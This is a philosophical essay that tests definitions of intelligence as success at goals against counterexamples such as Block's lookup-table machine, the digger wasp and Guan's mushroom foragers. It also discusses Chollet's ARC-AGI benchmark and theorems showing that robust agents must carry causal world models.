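Suppose a woman drives to the shop, forgets the milk and has to go back, which takes 20 minutes. Ten seconds' thought before she left would have saved the second trip. She has cognitive slack if a better habit was available, but one mistake does not show that, because even the best program makes some mistakes. Checking before every trip takes ten seconds each time, so it saves time overall if it prevents more than one extra journey in every 120 trips. She may forget things too rarely for checking to help,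 but it is hard to believe that no other small change of habit would help either.

Koralus's claim is plausible even without a survey of people's habits. A brain could run an enormous number of different programs, so it would be remarkable if nearly everyone had the best one. Russell himself says that much of what humans do is an accident of evolution, and that we have no reason to assume a human brain is configured in the best possible way.

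Koralus's theory of reasoning gives another reason to expect slack. According to Hoek's *Review of Philipp Koralus' Reason and Inquiry* (2023), the theory treats reasoning as an attempt to answer questions, and people commit fallacies when they discard a possible answer too early. A friend can often correct them by raising one more question. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), which applies the same theory to language models, adds that asking enough questions to be sure of a correct judgement often takes too much effort. Much of the gap between people and perfect reasoners is therefore not slack, but Koralus's argument needs only the small part that one more question would close with little effort.

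Some psychologists instead emphasize how well people use the brains they have. *Resource-rational analysis* treats human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources, and Russell says that many researchers now see apparent human irrationality this way. This view may correctly explain many particular mistakes, but to answer Koralus it would have to explain almost every mistake that almost everyone makes. It could also become impossible to test, because a researcher who can keep assuming more hidden limits on computation can make any behaviour look optimal.

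### Peter and the hypotenuse

A defender of bounded optimality might say that people get better at thinking because their brains change. Practice at thinking may improve the brain, as lifting weights strengthens muscles. In that case, a person could be doing the best she can with her current brain and still do better later, once it has improved.

Guan replies with the case of Peter, who has to find the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 cm and 4 cm long. Peter has never heard of Pythagoras' theorem. He carefully draws the triangle, measures the hypotenuse with a ruler and gets 5 cm, which takes him quite a long time. Immediately afterwards someone teaches him the theorem, and when asked the same question again, he answers in less than ten seconds.

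Peter's brain cannot have changed much in such a short time. It could have run the faster method all along, so his first attempt was not the best his brain could do. Guan thinks we would still call Peter fairly intelligent for working out that he could draw the triangle and measure it.

Russell and Subramanian define the machine as the fixed part of the agent, which runs whatever program it contains. What the agent has learned belongs to the program or to its memory, even if learning anything must change the brain a little. If a new fact counted as new hardware, Peter would have a different machine every time he changed his mind, and the distinction between machine and program would be useless.

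Peter's case differs from the one Koralus describes because Peter could not have discovered the theorem by thinking slightly more, and proving it himself might have taken far longer than using the ruler. His case raises a different problem. Bounded optimality counts the resources needed to run a program but not those needed to find it. The same problem arises with Savage's gambler. If computing the digit of π costs more than the prize, a bounded-optimal gambler will not compute it. But a program with the right digit already stored would do better than one that guesses, provided such bets come up often enough to justify the memory.

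If **E** contained only one environment, the best program could also have facts about the world written into it without any evidence for them, such as next week's winning lottery numbers. Including many possible environments prevents this, since the winning numbers differ between them, but it does not help Peter, because a theorem of geometry is true in every environment.

The asymptotic standard doesn't help Peter much either. If he could work thirty times faster, he might match the formula on this triangle. But most hypotenuses are not a whole number of centimetres, and each extra decimal place requires a drawing ten times as large, while the calculation takes only a little longer. No fixed increase in speed would let Peter keep up with the formula if people wanted ever more precise answers.

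### Changing the test or the threshold

Guan has a general formula for definitions of this kind, which makes it easier to see how a defender could respond. It adds two elements to the simpler formula in which performance must exceed a threshold D:

P[B(S(A, E)), T(A, E)] > D

S selects what to assess about the agent A, and T selects the environment to test it in. For calculative rationality, S selects an imaginary version of the agent with unlimited speed and memory. For bounded optimality, S selects the agent's program, and T treats the agent's own hardware as part of the environment. The program must do as well as any program could, so D cannot be a fixed value. A defender who wants to count Peter as intelligent can change T or choose a lower D.

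Changing T could mean counting an agent's knowledge among its limits, along with its speed and memory. Peter may then have done as well as anyone who did not know the theorem could, and learning it only changed the test. Guan objects that we would have to say what knowledge is in a machine. He thinks that a machine must understand things in order to know them, in which case whether machines understand would matter more to the question of AI than whether they are rational. This conclusion is premature, because Russell and Norvig already judge an agent by what it has perceived and what its designer built in, and a defender could count any stored information that the program can use, whether or not the machine understands it.

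A more serious problem is that counting knowledge as a limit does not remove cognitive slack. The woman who forgot the milk knew that she had run out and knew how to check, but she failed to use what she knew. The defender could count her habits of thought as limits too, but then almost the only program she could run would be the one she was already running, and everyone would be bounded-optimal, however badly they thought.

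The other option is to lower D. Guan considers a version that requires performance above that of a typical human. Peter's slow method might then be good enough, and ordinary slack would not matter. If "typical" means average, however, about half of all adults would fail, so the threshold would have to be well below that. The right threshold is also hard to identify. Peter could have drawn the triangle more slowly and still seemed intelligent. Guan doubts that we can identify the speed at which Peter would stop seeming intelligent, but allows that experiments might find it.

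We use words such as "tall" without a sharp boundary, so the lack of one is not a serious objection. A bigger disadvantage of a fixed threshold is that hardware matters again, because an agent could become intelligent by getting a faster processor, with no change to its program. If the threshold in the worked example were 0.75, no program would pass on the original machine, but two of the three would pass on the faster one. Using human performance as the standard also invites Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to tests that suit humans.

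### Intelligence as a matter of degree

A defender can avoid thresholds by saying that intelligence comes in degrees. Cognitive slack then shows only that most people could be slightly more intelligent than they are, which hardly anyone would deny. Peter was intelligent when he used the ruler, even though he could have done better.

If degrees of intelligence measure how close an agent comes to the best its own hardware allows, a simple thermostat could rank above every human. It may already run the best program its few parts can run, which would give it a perfect score, whereas all humans fall short of the best their brains allow.

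The degrees therefore have to measure performance itself, as they do for Legg and Hutter. Better hardware can then make an agent more intelligent. The agent running the slow program would rise from 0.50 to 0.95 on the faster machine. This is easier to accept for degrees than for a threshold, because we think of quickness as part of intelligence. Bounded optimality is then the best performance a given machine can achieve, and no longer defines intelligence. This keeps most of what Russell wanted, since he describes the bounded-optimal program as "the program that we should aim for", and an engineer can aim for it without supposing that anything less is unintelligent.

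Peter performs better after his lesson, so the definition still seems to imply, awkwardly, that learning one formula made him more intelligent. A defender can reply that the formula makes almost no difference to his performance across all the tasks he might face. She can also assess him over a long period that includes the lesson, so that his ability to learn from it counts from the beginning and being taught does not raise his score.

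Treating intelligence as a matter of degree therefore resolves the objection from cognitive slack. Setting a low enough threshold would also resolve it, but the threshold would be rather arbitrary. Neither approach helps with Guan's pairs of cases, in which the less intelligent agent gets the higher score.

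## Can something succeed without being intelligent?

Koralus compares a talented entrepreneur who runs several businesses with a man in a persistent vegetative state who owns a house in a neighbourhood that is becoming fashionable. The man's wealth grows slightly faster than the entrepreneur's. If we measure performance by growth in wealth, the man does better, even though he cannot think.

The obvious reply, as Guan puts it, is that the rise in price is not a result of anything the house owner did, so his performance should get the lowest possible score. This seems right, but it relies on a distinction between acting and not acting, which a measure of performance may not make. In Legg and Hutter's model, doing nothing can be one of the actions an agent chooses. Unlike the house owner, an investor who leaves her money alone during a stock market crash could have sold, so we might call her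 clever for doing nothing.

### Luck

Guan therefore replaces the man with Mary, who is conscious and healthy but understands nothing about investment. She loves her house and would not sell it at any price. As its value rises, her wealth also grows faster than the entrepreneur's.

A defender of the goal-achievement definition can reply that it is a mistake to judge Mary by her wealth, because her goal was to keep her house, not to make money. Refusing to sell was an effective way to do that, and nothing about her decision seems unintelligent.

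Guan answers by changing Mary's reasons. Mary now wants to make money, and she keeps the house because she believes that the things she loves will increase in value. She makes a profit, but only because a silly belief happened to lead her to the right decision.

Another reply is that expected success matters, not actual success. Mary's belief is no better than Ben's dream about the coin. If she has no evidence that the price will rise, she has no reason to expect a profit, and she gets no credit for making one.

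But suppose she does have evidence. The council has written to tell her that it will build a railway station at the end of her street, and any sensible investor would keep the house. Mary has read the letter, but she still keeps the house only because she loves it. She meets Russell and Norvig's standard even though her reasoning may be as silly as before, because the standard doesn't depend on her reasons.

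We can catch this mistake by asking what Mary would have done if the letter had been different. If the council had announced a sewage works, a sensible investor would have sold, but Mary would have stayed. Pavese's *Intelligence Socialism* quotes a similar test from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A marksman who hits the bull's eye has skill, and not just luck, if he can hit it or come close again when the wind strengthens, the range changes and the target moves.

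Suppose the station and the sewage works were equally likely. Mary's wealth grows by 10% with the station and shrinks by 10% with the sewage works, so on average it does not change. The entrepreneur, who adjusts her plans to the news, gains 8% in one case and 2% in the other, an average of 5%. She does better than Mary on average, even though Mary did better in the case that happened.

This test also explains why Ben's bet was stupid, since anyone who kept offering his terms because of dreams would lose money. If a defender instead judges agents across many tasks, as Guan suggests, the house owner fails nearly all of them, but Mary may manage the rest of her life well. Using Ryle's test, the defender can accept this about Mary and still criticise her decision.

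The test requires us to decide which circumstances to vary. If house prices rose almost everywhere in Mary's country for fifty years, her method would have worked in nearly any street where she might have lived. We could include rarer circumstances, but we can't include them all, because even an excellent marksman will miss in a hurricane. It seems natural to vary whatever an investor ought to pay attention to, such as news about the neighbourhood. But then we need some idea of what an intelligent investor pays attention to before we can apply the test. Our everyday judgements of skill are just as imprecise, and they usually work well enough.

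### Block's lookup-table machine

In 1981 Block described an imaginary machine that succeeds without luck and passes Ryle's test. He was arguing against definitions of intelligence based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought judges were too easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by picking out key words such as "father" and giving stock replies. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

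Block therefore considered a more demanding definition that doesn't depend on a judge. Under this definition, a machine is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

To build Block's machine, programmers first list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They keep only those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They then record these conversations on tape.

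When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one, and prints the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The list would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms (about 10^80). With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^1,000, or 10^4000, possible strings of 1,000 words, though most of them are nonsense. Block estimated the number by counting sentences instead. He supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations.

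A second version of the machine saves space by storing the conversations as a tree. At each point, it stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of branches depends only on the judge's possible sentences. If the judge types half of the 100 sentences, the tree has about 10^750 branches.

Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Halina describes a similar real case in *Kinds of Intelligence*. In the 1970s, some amusement arcades let customers play noughts and crosses against a chicken, which seldom lost. The chicken pecked a switch when a light flashed, and an electronic circuit then chose the move.

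Block gives another example, which he had heard was true. Jones, a beginner at chess, plays two grandmasters at once, playing white in one game and black in the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. He is certain either to win one game and lose the other or to draw both, which is a brilliant result for a beginner. Once we learn how he did it, we no longer take the result as evidence of intelligence.

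Jones and the chicken fail Ryle's test, because Jones would lose to either grandmaster alone and the chicken cannot play without the circuit. The lookup-table machine passes, because it replies sensibly whatever the judge types.

Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is extremely simple, since all it does is match sentences and print the next one. His objection doesn't depend on the machine repeating other people's ideas. He would judge it the same way if the recorded tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. On this view, Martians who behaved like us but processed information very differently could still be intelligent.

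The same idea applies to actions as well as words. A robot whose cameras record the world as a grid of black and white dots could receive only a finite number of different sequences of pictures in an hour. Programmers could therefore, in principle, list them all and store a suitable action for each. Block argues that such a robot could have every behavioural capacity that people have.

The table could also get a very high score for universal intelligence. Because Legg and Hutter cap the total reward, AIXI must collect nearly all of its reward within a finite number of turns. A big enough table could copy AIXI's moves for that long and score as close to AIXI as you like. It would then outscore any person, which would make it one half of another of Guan's pairs.

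### Do only results matter?

Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They admit it is "worrisome" that a machine could pass the Turing Test without any apparent intelligence. But they want to know how well a machine works, and they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, since either way it has an amazing ability to solve problems.

This is a reasonable position for an engineer, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that success is the same as intelligence. Legg and Hutter can call the table intelligent only because it meets their definition, and Block questions whether such definitions are right. He compares them to a definition of life that includes paper clips. We could reject that definition without having a better one.

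Another objection is that the machine could never exist. Block answers that anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies is saying what intelligence is, so even an imaginary exception counts against the definition. He is also less sure than most people that the machine is physically impossible. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head. And a machine that only had to do as well as ordinary people, who misread things and get bored, might need far fewer stored conversations if it also used some of Weizenbaum's tricks.

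The paper *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. If so, we could keep a behavioural definition of intelligence. But the programmers could store exactly what some real person would say throughout the test, so any difference in behaviour would have to show up after the test.

Unlike a person, the machine runs out of replies when its tapes end. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. A critic could say that we would pass it if we had unlimited memory and never died or got bored, but the critic is then talking about the mechanisms inside us, as Block wants us to do.

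### Efficiency

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization, so a system that wastes resources counts as less intelligent. The lookup-table machine is extremely wasteful, because its table has more entries than there are atoms in the universe. This is a clearer reason for calling the machine unintelligent than Block's. He says that its processing lacks the necessary "richness", but admits that he cannot say much about what richness is.

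Block had considered a similar proposal, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had said that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work. Under Dennett's proposal, a machine's sensible replies show intelligence only if it produces them in a way that avoids this explosion.

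Block replies that this accepts his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on how a machine produces its behaviour. That is true, but a defender of the goal-achievement definition has to concede little, because we can often tell how much time, space and energy a machine uses without knowing how it works. Russell and Subramanian already count thinking time as part of performance, and we could count memory too.

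Block also objects that the proposal is ambiguous. If a machine only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion long enough to do its job, some version of the lookup table may qualify as intelligent. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because our methods may also work only on problems of limited size.

Block also describes a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. Simulating you for two hours takes about twice as much work as simulating you for one, so there is no combinatorial explosion. He thinks the computer would imitate your thinking without doing any thinking itself. Yudkowsky's condition deals with this case better than Dennett's, because tracking every particle would take vastly more computing than your brain needs to produce the same words.

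Block suggests that a computer working from a complete theory of your psychology might not think either. It could be much more efficient, so Yudkowsky's condition might not exclude it. But it is much less clear that this computer would be unintelligent, and Block says his argument here is incomplete.

Legg and Hutter object to making efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. One proposal they discuss, by W. D. Smith, tests agents only on problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly. They reply that an agent that could also solve some harder problems would surely be more intelligent. This is a good objection to leaving out hard problems, but it gives us no reason to ignore efficiency when two agents solve the same problems.

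It is harder to decide which resources to count. The tree version of Block's machine is very quick, since it only has to follow one branch after each remark. It mainly needs memory, which might be plentiful in a world where the tapes could fit inside a head. The same problem affects bounded optimality. On a computer with enough memory, a table might be the best program, because it could answer faster than programs that have to compute their answers.

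Writing even a small table would take a lot of work, and we could count that work too. But there is none to count if the tapes come into existence by accident.

Such machines would be so inefficient that we have good reason not to expect them in our world, and so to treat wide success as evidence of intelligence. But inefficiency may not be what makes the table unintelligent. If a table that fitted inside a head and took no resources to make would still be no more intelligent than a toaster, it lacks something other than efficiency.

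### Fixed instinct

An instinct is a little like a small lookup table, because evolution has stored a response before the animal needs it. The usual example is the digger wasp. She paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside. She then pulls the cricket in and lays her eggs beside it so her young will have food when they hatch.

The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that, while a wasp was inside checking her burrow, he had moved the cricket she had left at the entrance a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance, and went in to check again. He did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later used the word "sphexish", from the wasp's scientific name, *Sphex*, for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical.

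The story is misleading. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) points out that Fabre got mixed results. In another colony, the first wasp he tested dragged the cricket straight into her burrow after two or three trials, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, elsewhere, he found wasps he could fool every time. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham also tested a wasp that stopped repeating herself.

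A 1931 popular science book described both Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' result. According to Keijzer, the engineer Wooldridge probably took the story from that book in 1963, but left out the Peckhams and Fabre's name. Hofstadter and Dennett then quoted Wooldridge, and the story spread among philosophers and cognitive scientists who had little reason to check it. Halina adds that in later experiments some wasps repeated the routine for longer but eventually adapted, and that the repeated checks may be useful to them.

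An imaginary wasp that successfully raised her young by a completely fixed routine would still be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence is the same thing as success. A defender of the claim can reply, as with Mary, that the success does not last when circumstances change.

The desert ant's navigation is a real example of rigidity. Halina reports that if someone moves an ant and its food before the ant heads home, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the original spot, then searches for the nest where it ends up.

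The ant may still have some intelligence. Halina argues that an animal's behavior is unlikely to consist entirely of rigid responses, and that people rely on simple rules too. In one task, people or animals have to get a reward out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Even adult humans seem to follow a rule of thumb instead of working out what will happen, although they presumably know that unsupported objects fall.

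Inborn abilities are not always rigid either. In one experiment, researchers showed newly hatched ducklings a pair of objects that were either the same or different in shape or colour. The ducklings later preferred new pairs with the same relation, which they could not have done by recognising the original objects. So the problem with the wasp in the story is that her routine never changes, not that she was born with it.

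### Coelho Mollo's behavioural account

Coelho Mollo builds his own account from the four features he found in earlier definitions. He calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, *general* (suited to varied circumstances), *flexible* (changing appropriately when circumstances change), *goal-directed* and *adaptive* (informed by past experience).

He can separate intelligence from rationality because none of these features requires the best possible choice. In economics and evolutionary biology, rationality usually means choosing the best option or coming close to it. In philosophy and psychology, it also involves reasoning, and the standard is still demanding. He can call Deep Blue's moves rational without calling it intelligent, because it lacks generality.

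This account handles luck well. The man in the vegetative state does not behave at all, so he has none of the four features. Mary's decision is not flexible, because she would have made it whatever happened to the price. Mary may still be intelligent, because most of her behaviour may have nothing to do with her house.

The account also excludes the wasp in the story, whose routine is neither flexible nor adaptive. It is less clear whether the account excludes the wasps that stopped repeating themselves. They changed their behaviour after a few trials, but this alone does not show that they behave flexibly often enough, or in enough kinds of situation. Coelho Mollo says we need experiments to find out whether simple organisms such as plants and bacteria meet his standard, and the same seems true of wasps.

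The account does not exclude the lookup-table machine, which can talk about any subject, respond to a surprising remark, and take account of what the judge said earlier. Pavese, who defends a similar definition, concedes that such a machine might well satisfy it.

Coelho Mollo could say that the machine has no goals. But if we judge its goals by its behaviour, a machine that talks exactly like Aunt Bertha seems to have Aunt Bertha's goals. If we say it lacks those goals because of how it works, we have accepted Block's conclusion.

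Coelho Mollo says the machine is irrelevant to his purpose, because it is impossible under the laws of nature and he wants only a working description. He calls the four features symptoms. A symptom can be a reliable sign of an illness without being the illness, so his account can be useful even if intelligence is not the same as successful behaviour.

Symptoms of intelligence are reliable evidence of it only when a system could not have stored suitable responses in advance. Nobody could store a reply to everything a person might say in an hour, but a system could pass a test of 60 fixed questions with just 60 stored answers.

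## Does success across many tasks guarantee intelligence?

Psychologists give people an IQ test lasting an hour or two instead of testing them on everything, because people who do well on it tend to do well at many other mental tasks. A defender of the goal-achievement definition could similarly call a machine intelligent if it scored well enough on a short test. Guan objects that a machine may pass such a test and still fail on questions that differ only slightly from those on the test.

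### Test scores and robustness

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some users reported that it had scored above 80 on an IQ test and 147 on a verbal one. Guan gave it the words "unreal", "street", "grasp", "unwind" and "wrong", and asked whether they were all opposites of words beginning with R. ChatGPT said yes, and gave "road" as the opposite of "street". After two more questions, it listed the same pairs of words but changed its answer to no, and added that "wrong" begins with U. In two new sessions with slightly different wording, it answered yes once and no once.

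Someone who understands opposites and can spell would give the same answer however the question was phrased. ChatGPT's answers depended on details that should not have mattered, so a right answer would have been weak evidence of how it would do on the next question.

Guan compares this to overfitting, in which a model fits the data it was built from so closely that it does badly on new data from the same source. The formula that continued 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 was an example. If points are scattered around a straight line, a flexible enough curve can pass through all of them and then miss the next one by a lot. The line misses most of the points slightly but predicts new ones well. Teachers guard against a similar problem when they test multiplication with questions like 43 × 24, since a child can answer 7 × 3 by adding 7 three times without knowing how to multiply.

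Guan concludes that a good score is evidence of intelligence only if the test-taker would do about as well on similar tasks. The test alone cannot show this. IQ tests work for people because someone who can answer one question about opposites can usually answer another.

Current models rarely get a question this simple wrong. But a right answer to Guan's exact question would now prove little, because developers may have trained their models on it. A better test would use new words each time.

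Researchers also disagree about what such failures mean. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, those who think intelligence is a single universal capacity tend to treat failures as engineering problems that more data or larger models will solve, while those who think there are many kinds of intelligence tend to see them as signs of a basic difference between the machine and us. The progress since 2022 favours the first group's prediction about this kind of mistake, but it doesn't show that the machines now answer the way we do.

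Guan's objection works against short tests, but few people who define intelligence as success rely on such tests. Universal intelligence, for example, covers every computable environment, so an agent that failed whenever the wording changed would score lower.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects more generally to judging intelligence by skill. He argues that developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a task by writing their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's programmers did with chess, or by training it on an enormous amount of data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, some players below championship level found ways to beat it within days.

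Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his measure works roughly like this:

intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the learner has already encountered. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game with a difficulty of 20, and each starts with 5 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 5 units of practice and the other needs 95. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of knowledge and practice gives the first person a score of 20 ÷ 10 = 2 and the second a score of 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2, although they now play equally well.

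Someone who learns Italian quickly because she already speaks Spanish also scores lower on this measure than someone who learns it as quickly knowing only English, which seems right. The lookup-table machine scores close to zero because it starts with everything it will ever need.

Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter do with environments, so nobody can calculate them exactly. In practice he tries to hold prior knowledge constant. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of small pictures. The same hidden rule turns the first picture in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new picture. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks almost everyone acquires early in life, such as how to count and that objects persist.

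Language models did badly at first. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computing power. OpenAI had also trained the model on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. This score, too, was therefore partly due to training data and computing power, although the test puzzles were new and no earlier model had come close. Chollet's formula does not count computing power, but he mentions it as another resource that could be included.

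The puzzles in the second version, released in 2025, often combine several rules. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on this version. The third version replaces the puzzles with simple games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the aim by trying things. It compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need, which is closer to measuring how efficiently the player learns.

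If intelligence is efficient learning, then it isn't the same as success, since two equally successful agents can differ in how efficiently they learn. Efficient learners usually succeed more often over a lifetime of new tasks, and a defender of the goal-achievement definition could point to this. But it doesn't apply to an agent that started with so much knowledge that it rarely had to learn.

### Three ways to avoid a mushroom

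Guan also thinks that broad success is possible without the right kind of learning. He imagines three people who come across strange-looking, poisonous mushrooms.

Adam finds the mushrooms disgusting and walks away. He has never eaten one, and his disgust is instinctive. Chris has eaten them many times and vomited each time. He now associates them with sickness strongly enough to avoid them most of the time. Betty ate them once and vomited. She thought about it, realised that the mushrooms had probably made her sick, and never ate them again.

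All three now do the sensible thing, but Guan thinks that only Betty acts intelligently. He concludes that intelligence requires causal learning, or working out what causes what. An association is only a tendency for two things to occur together. It can be stronger or weaker, but unlike causation, it has no direction. Mushrooms can make you vomit, but vomiting doesn't produce mushrooms.

Guan then imagines a machine that learns only by association and does as well as a person in ordinary life. He calls such machines "super-animals" and takes the idea partly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl argued that machine learning resembles the slow process that gave eagles their superb eyesight, not the much faster one by which people invented spectacles and telescopes. If a super-animal is possible and is not intelligent, then success across a very wide range of tasks doesn't guarantee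 intelligence.

Guan claims only that instinct and association are not enough. He accepts that they are useful and that people probably need both to learn about causes.

The comparison between Chris and Betty is less convincing than it looks, because Betty also learns much faster. Chollet's measure would rank her above Chris without any reference to causes. Learning quickly doesn't require reflection either, since rats avoid a new taste after falling ill just once. If Chris had stopped after one bad experience, he would seem much less stupid.

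Chris also learns something about causes from this association. Eating is his own action, so when he learns that vomiting follows it, he learns what will happen if he eats. To see what he lacks, we need a case in which two things occur together but one doesn't cause the other.

Suppose most red mushrooms in a forest are poisonous, but the colour itself is harmless. Someone then dyes some safe white mushrooms red and tells everyone. If Chris has only learned to associate red with sickness, he will leave the dyed mushrooms behind. Betty will eat them if she has worked out that the colour doesn't make people ill.

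### Success when the world changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this difference must show up if someone changes the environment in enough ways. They describe the environment as a set of variables, such as a mushroom's colour and whether it is poisonous. Arrows show which variables directly cause which others, and probabilities show how strongly. An agent makes one decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and some of the variables.

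Someone can then intervene on any variable, for example by dyeing every mushroom red. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent does almost as well as possible after every intervention in a broad class, and after any random mixture of them. The agent knows which intervention has happened, which makes its task easier. They also assume that no single decision is best whatever the environment is like, and that the decision doesn't change any variable that affects the score.

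Given these assumptions, an observer who knows how the agent is scored can work out the causes from the agent's decisions alone. Suppose a forager scores 1 for eating a safe mushroom, −1 for eating a poisonous one and 0 for eating nothing. She must decide before seeing the mushroom. With probability *q* it will be picked at random and dyed red, and otherwise it will be one that someone has injected with poison.

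If 20% of the dyed mushrooms are poisonous, her average score from eating is

*q*(0.8 − 0.2) − (1 − *q*) = 1.6*q* − 1

She should therefore eat if *q* is above 0.625. An observer who varies *q* and sees her start eating at 0.625 can infer the 20%. If she thought dyeing a mushroom red made it poisonous nine times in ten, she would refuse to eat at any value of *q*. The observer can repeat the test with mushrooms dyed white. If she starts eating at the same value of *q*, the colour doesn't affect the poison.

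The proof applies the same method to every variable that affects the score, even indirectly. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition that, to keep control of the result, the agent has to account for the result's direct causes, then the causes of those, and so on.

The theorem holds for almost all environments, because the exceptions require probabilities that happen to cancel exactly. If the agent performs slightly below optimal, the observer gets slightly less accurate probabilities and may miss some weak causes. A later paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves things around a factory.

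### Success at many goals

Another theorem keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue long sequences of goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to its charger. The paper proves that if the agent does this well enough, an observer can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each result. The paper calls this information a world model.

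Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. We let it choose between two goals: the door opens at most *r* times in 100 presses, or the door opens more than *r* times. Its first move commits it to its choice. A good agent will choose "more than *r*" if *r* is small and "at most *r*" if *r* is large. If it switches when *r* reaches 30, the door must open on about 30% of presses.

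For an agent that makes mistakes, the estimate may be off by up to

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

where *P* is the true probability, *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its chance of success may fall short of the best possible. Suppose *P* is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, so δ is 0.5. If it can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. If it can handle 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have very accurate information if it can pursue long enough goals.

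The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. Adam's disgust could work like this, since walking away from one mushroom doesn't require a plan.

They also assume that the agent sees the whole environment, that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes environments where a mistake can be fatal, such as a forest with deadly mushrooms.

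Later work weakened some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of goals, instead of on every goal. Richens and colleagues had already found, in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, that the probabilities worked out from their agents' choices were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

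An agent needs to know less about causes to achieve many goals in an unchanging world than to succeed in a changing one. In a forest where nobody dyes the mushrooms, an agent could achieve every goal without knowing whether the colour causes the poison or the poison causes the colour, because it only has to know what its own actions lead to.

### Do the theorems rule out the super-animal?

The 2024 theorem rules out an agent that does almost perfectly under every intervention but has no information about causes. However, Guan's super-animal only has to do as well as a person in ordinary life, and people fall well short of the theorem's standard. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can cope with fewer changes to have a less complete picture of the causes, but they don't prove how complete that picture must be. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions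 that never affect whether it achieves its goals.

Even so, ordinary life changes a good deal. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms, because her old associations between the two may no longer hold. A super-animal that could do every human job would face many changes like this. If it could not cope with them, a defender of the goal-achievement definition could say it was less successful than a person and therefore less intelligent.

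The theorems also concern the information in an agent's behaviour, whereas Guan's objection is about how the agent learns. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown whether an agent uses its world model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. A big enough lookup table would satisfy the theorem, and so would a version of Adam whom evolution had given the right instinct for every possible change to the forest.

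Learning by association can also supply information about causes. A language model learns to predict the next word, and many of the texts it learns from describe experiments. It could learn from them that the dye is harmless without ever testing a mushroom. Richens and Everitt note that language models do very well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagree about whether the models reason causally.

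Neither theorem covers knowledge of what caused a specific event. Betty, for example, wondered what had made her sick on a particular day. On one common view of causation, which Guan says AI researchers usually favour, this means asking whether she would have been well if she had not eaten the mushrooms. Nayebi shows that an agent can perform perfectly on every goal in his test and still lack the information to answer such questions.

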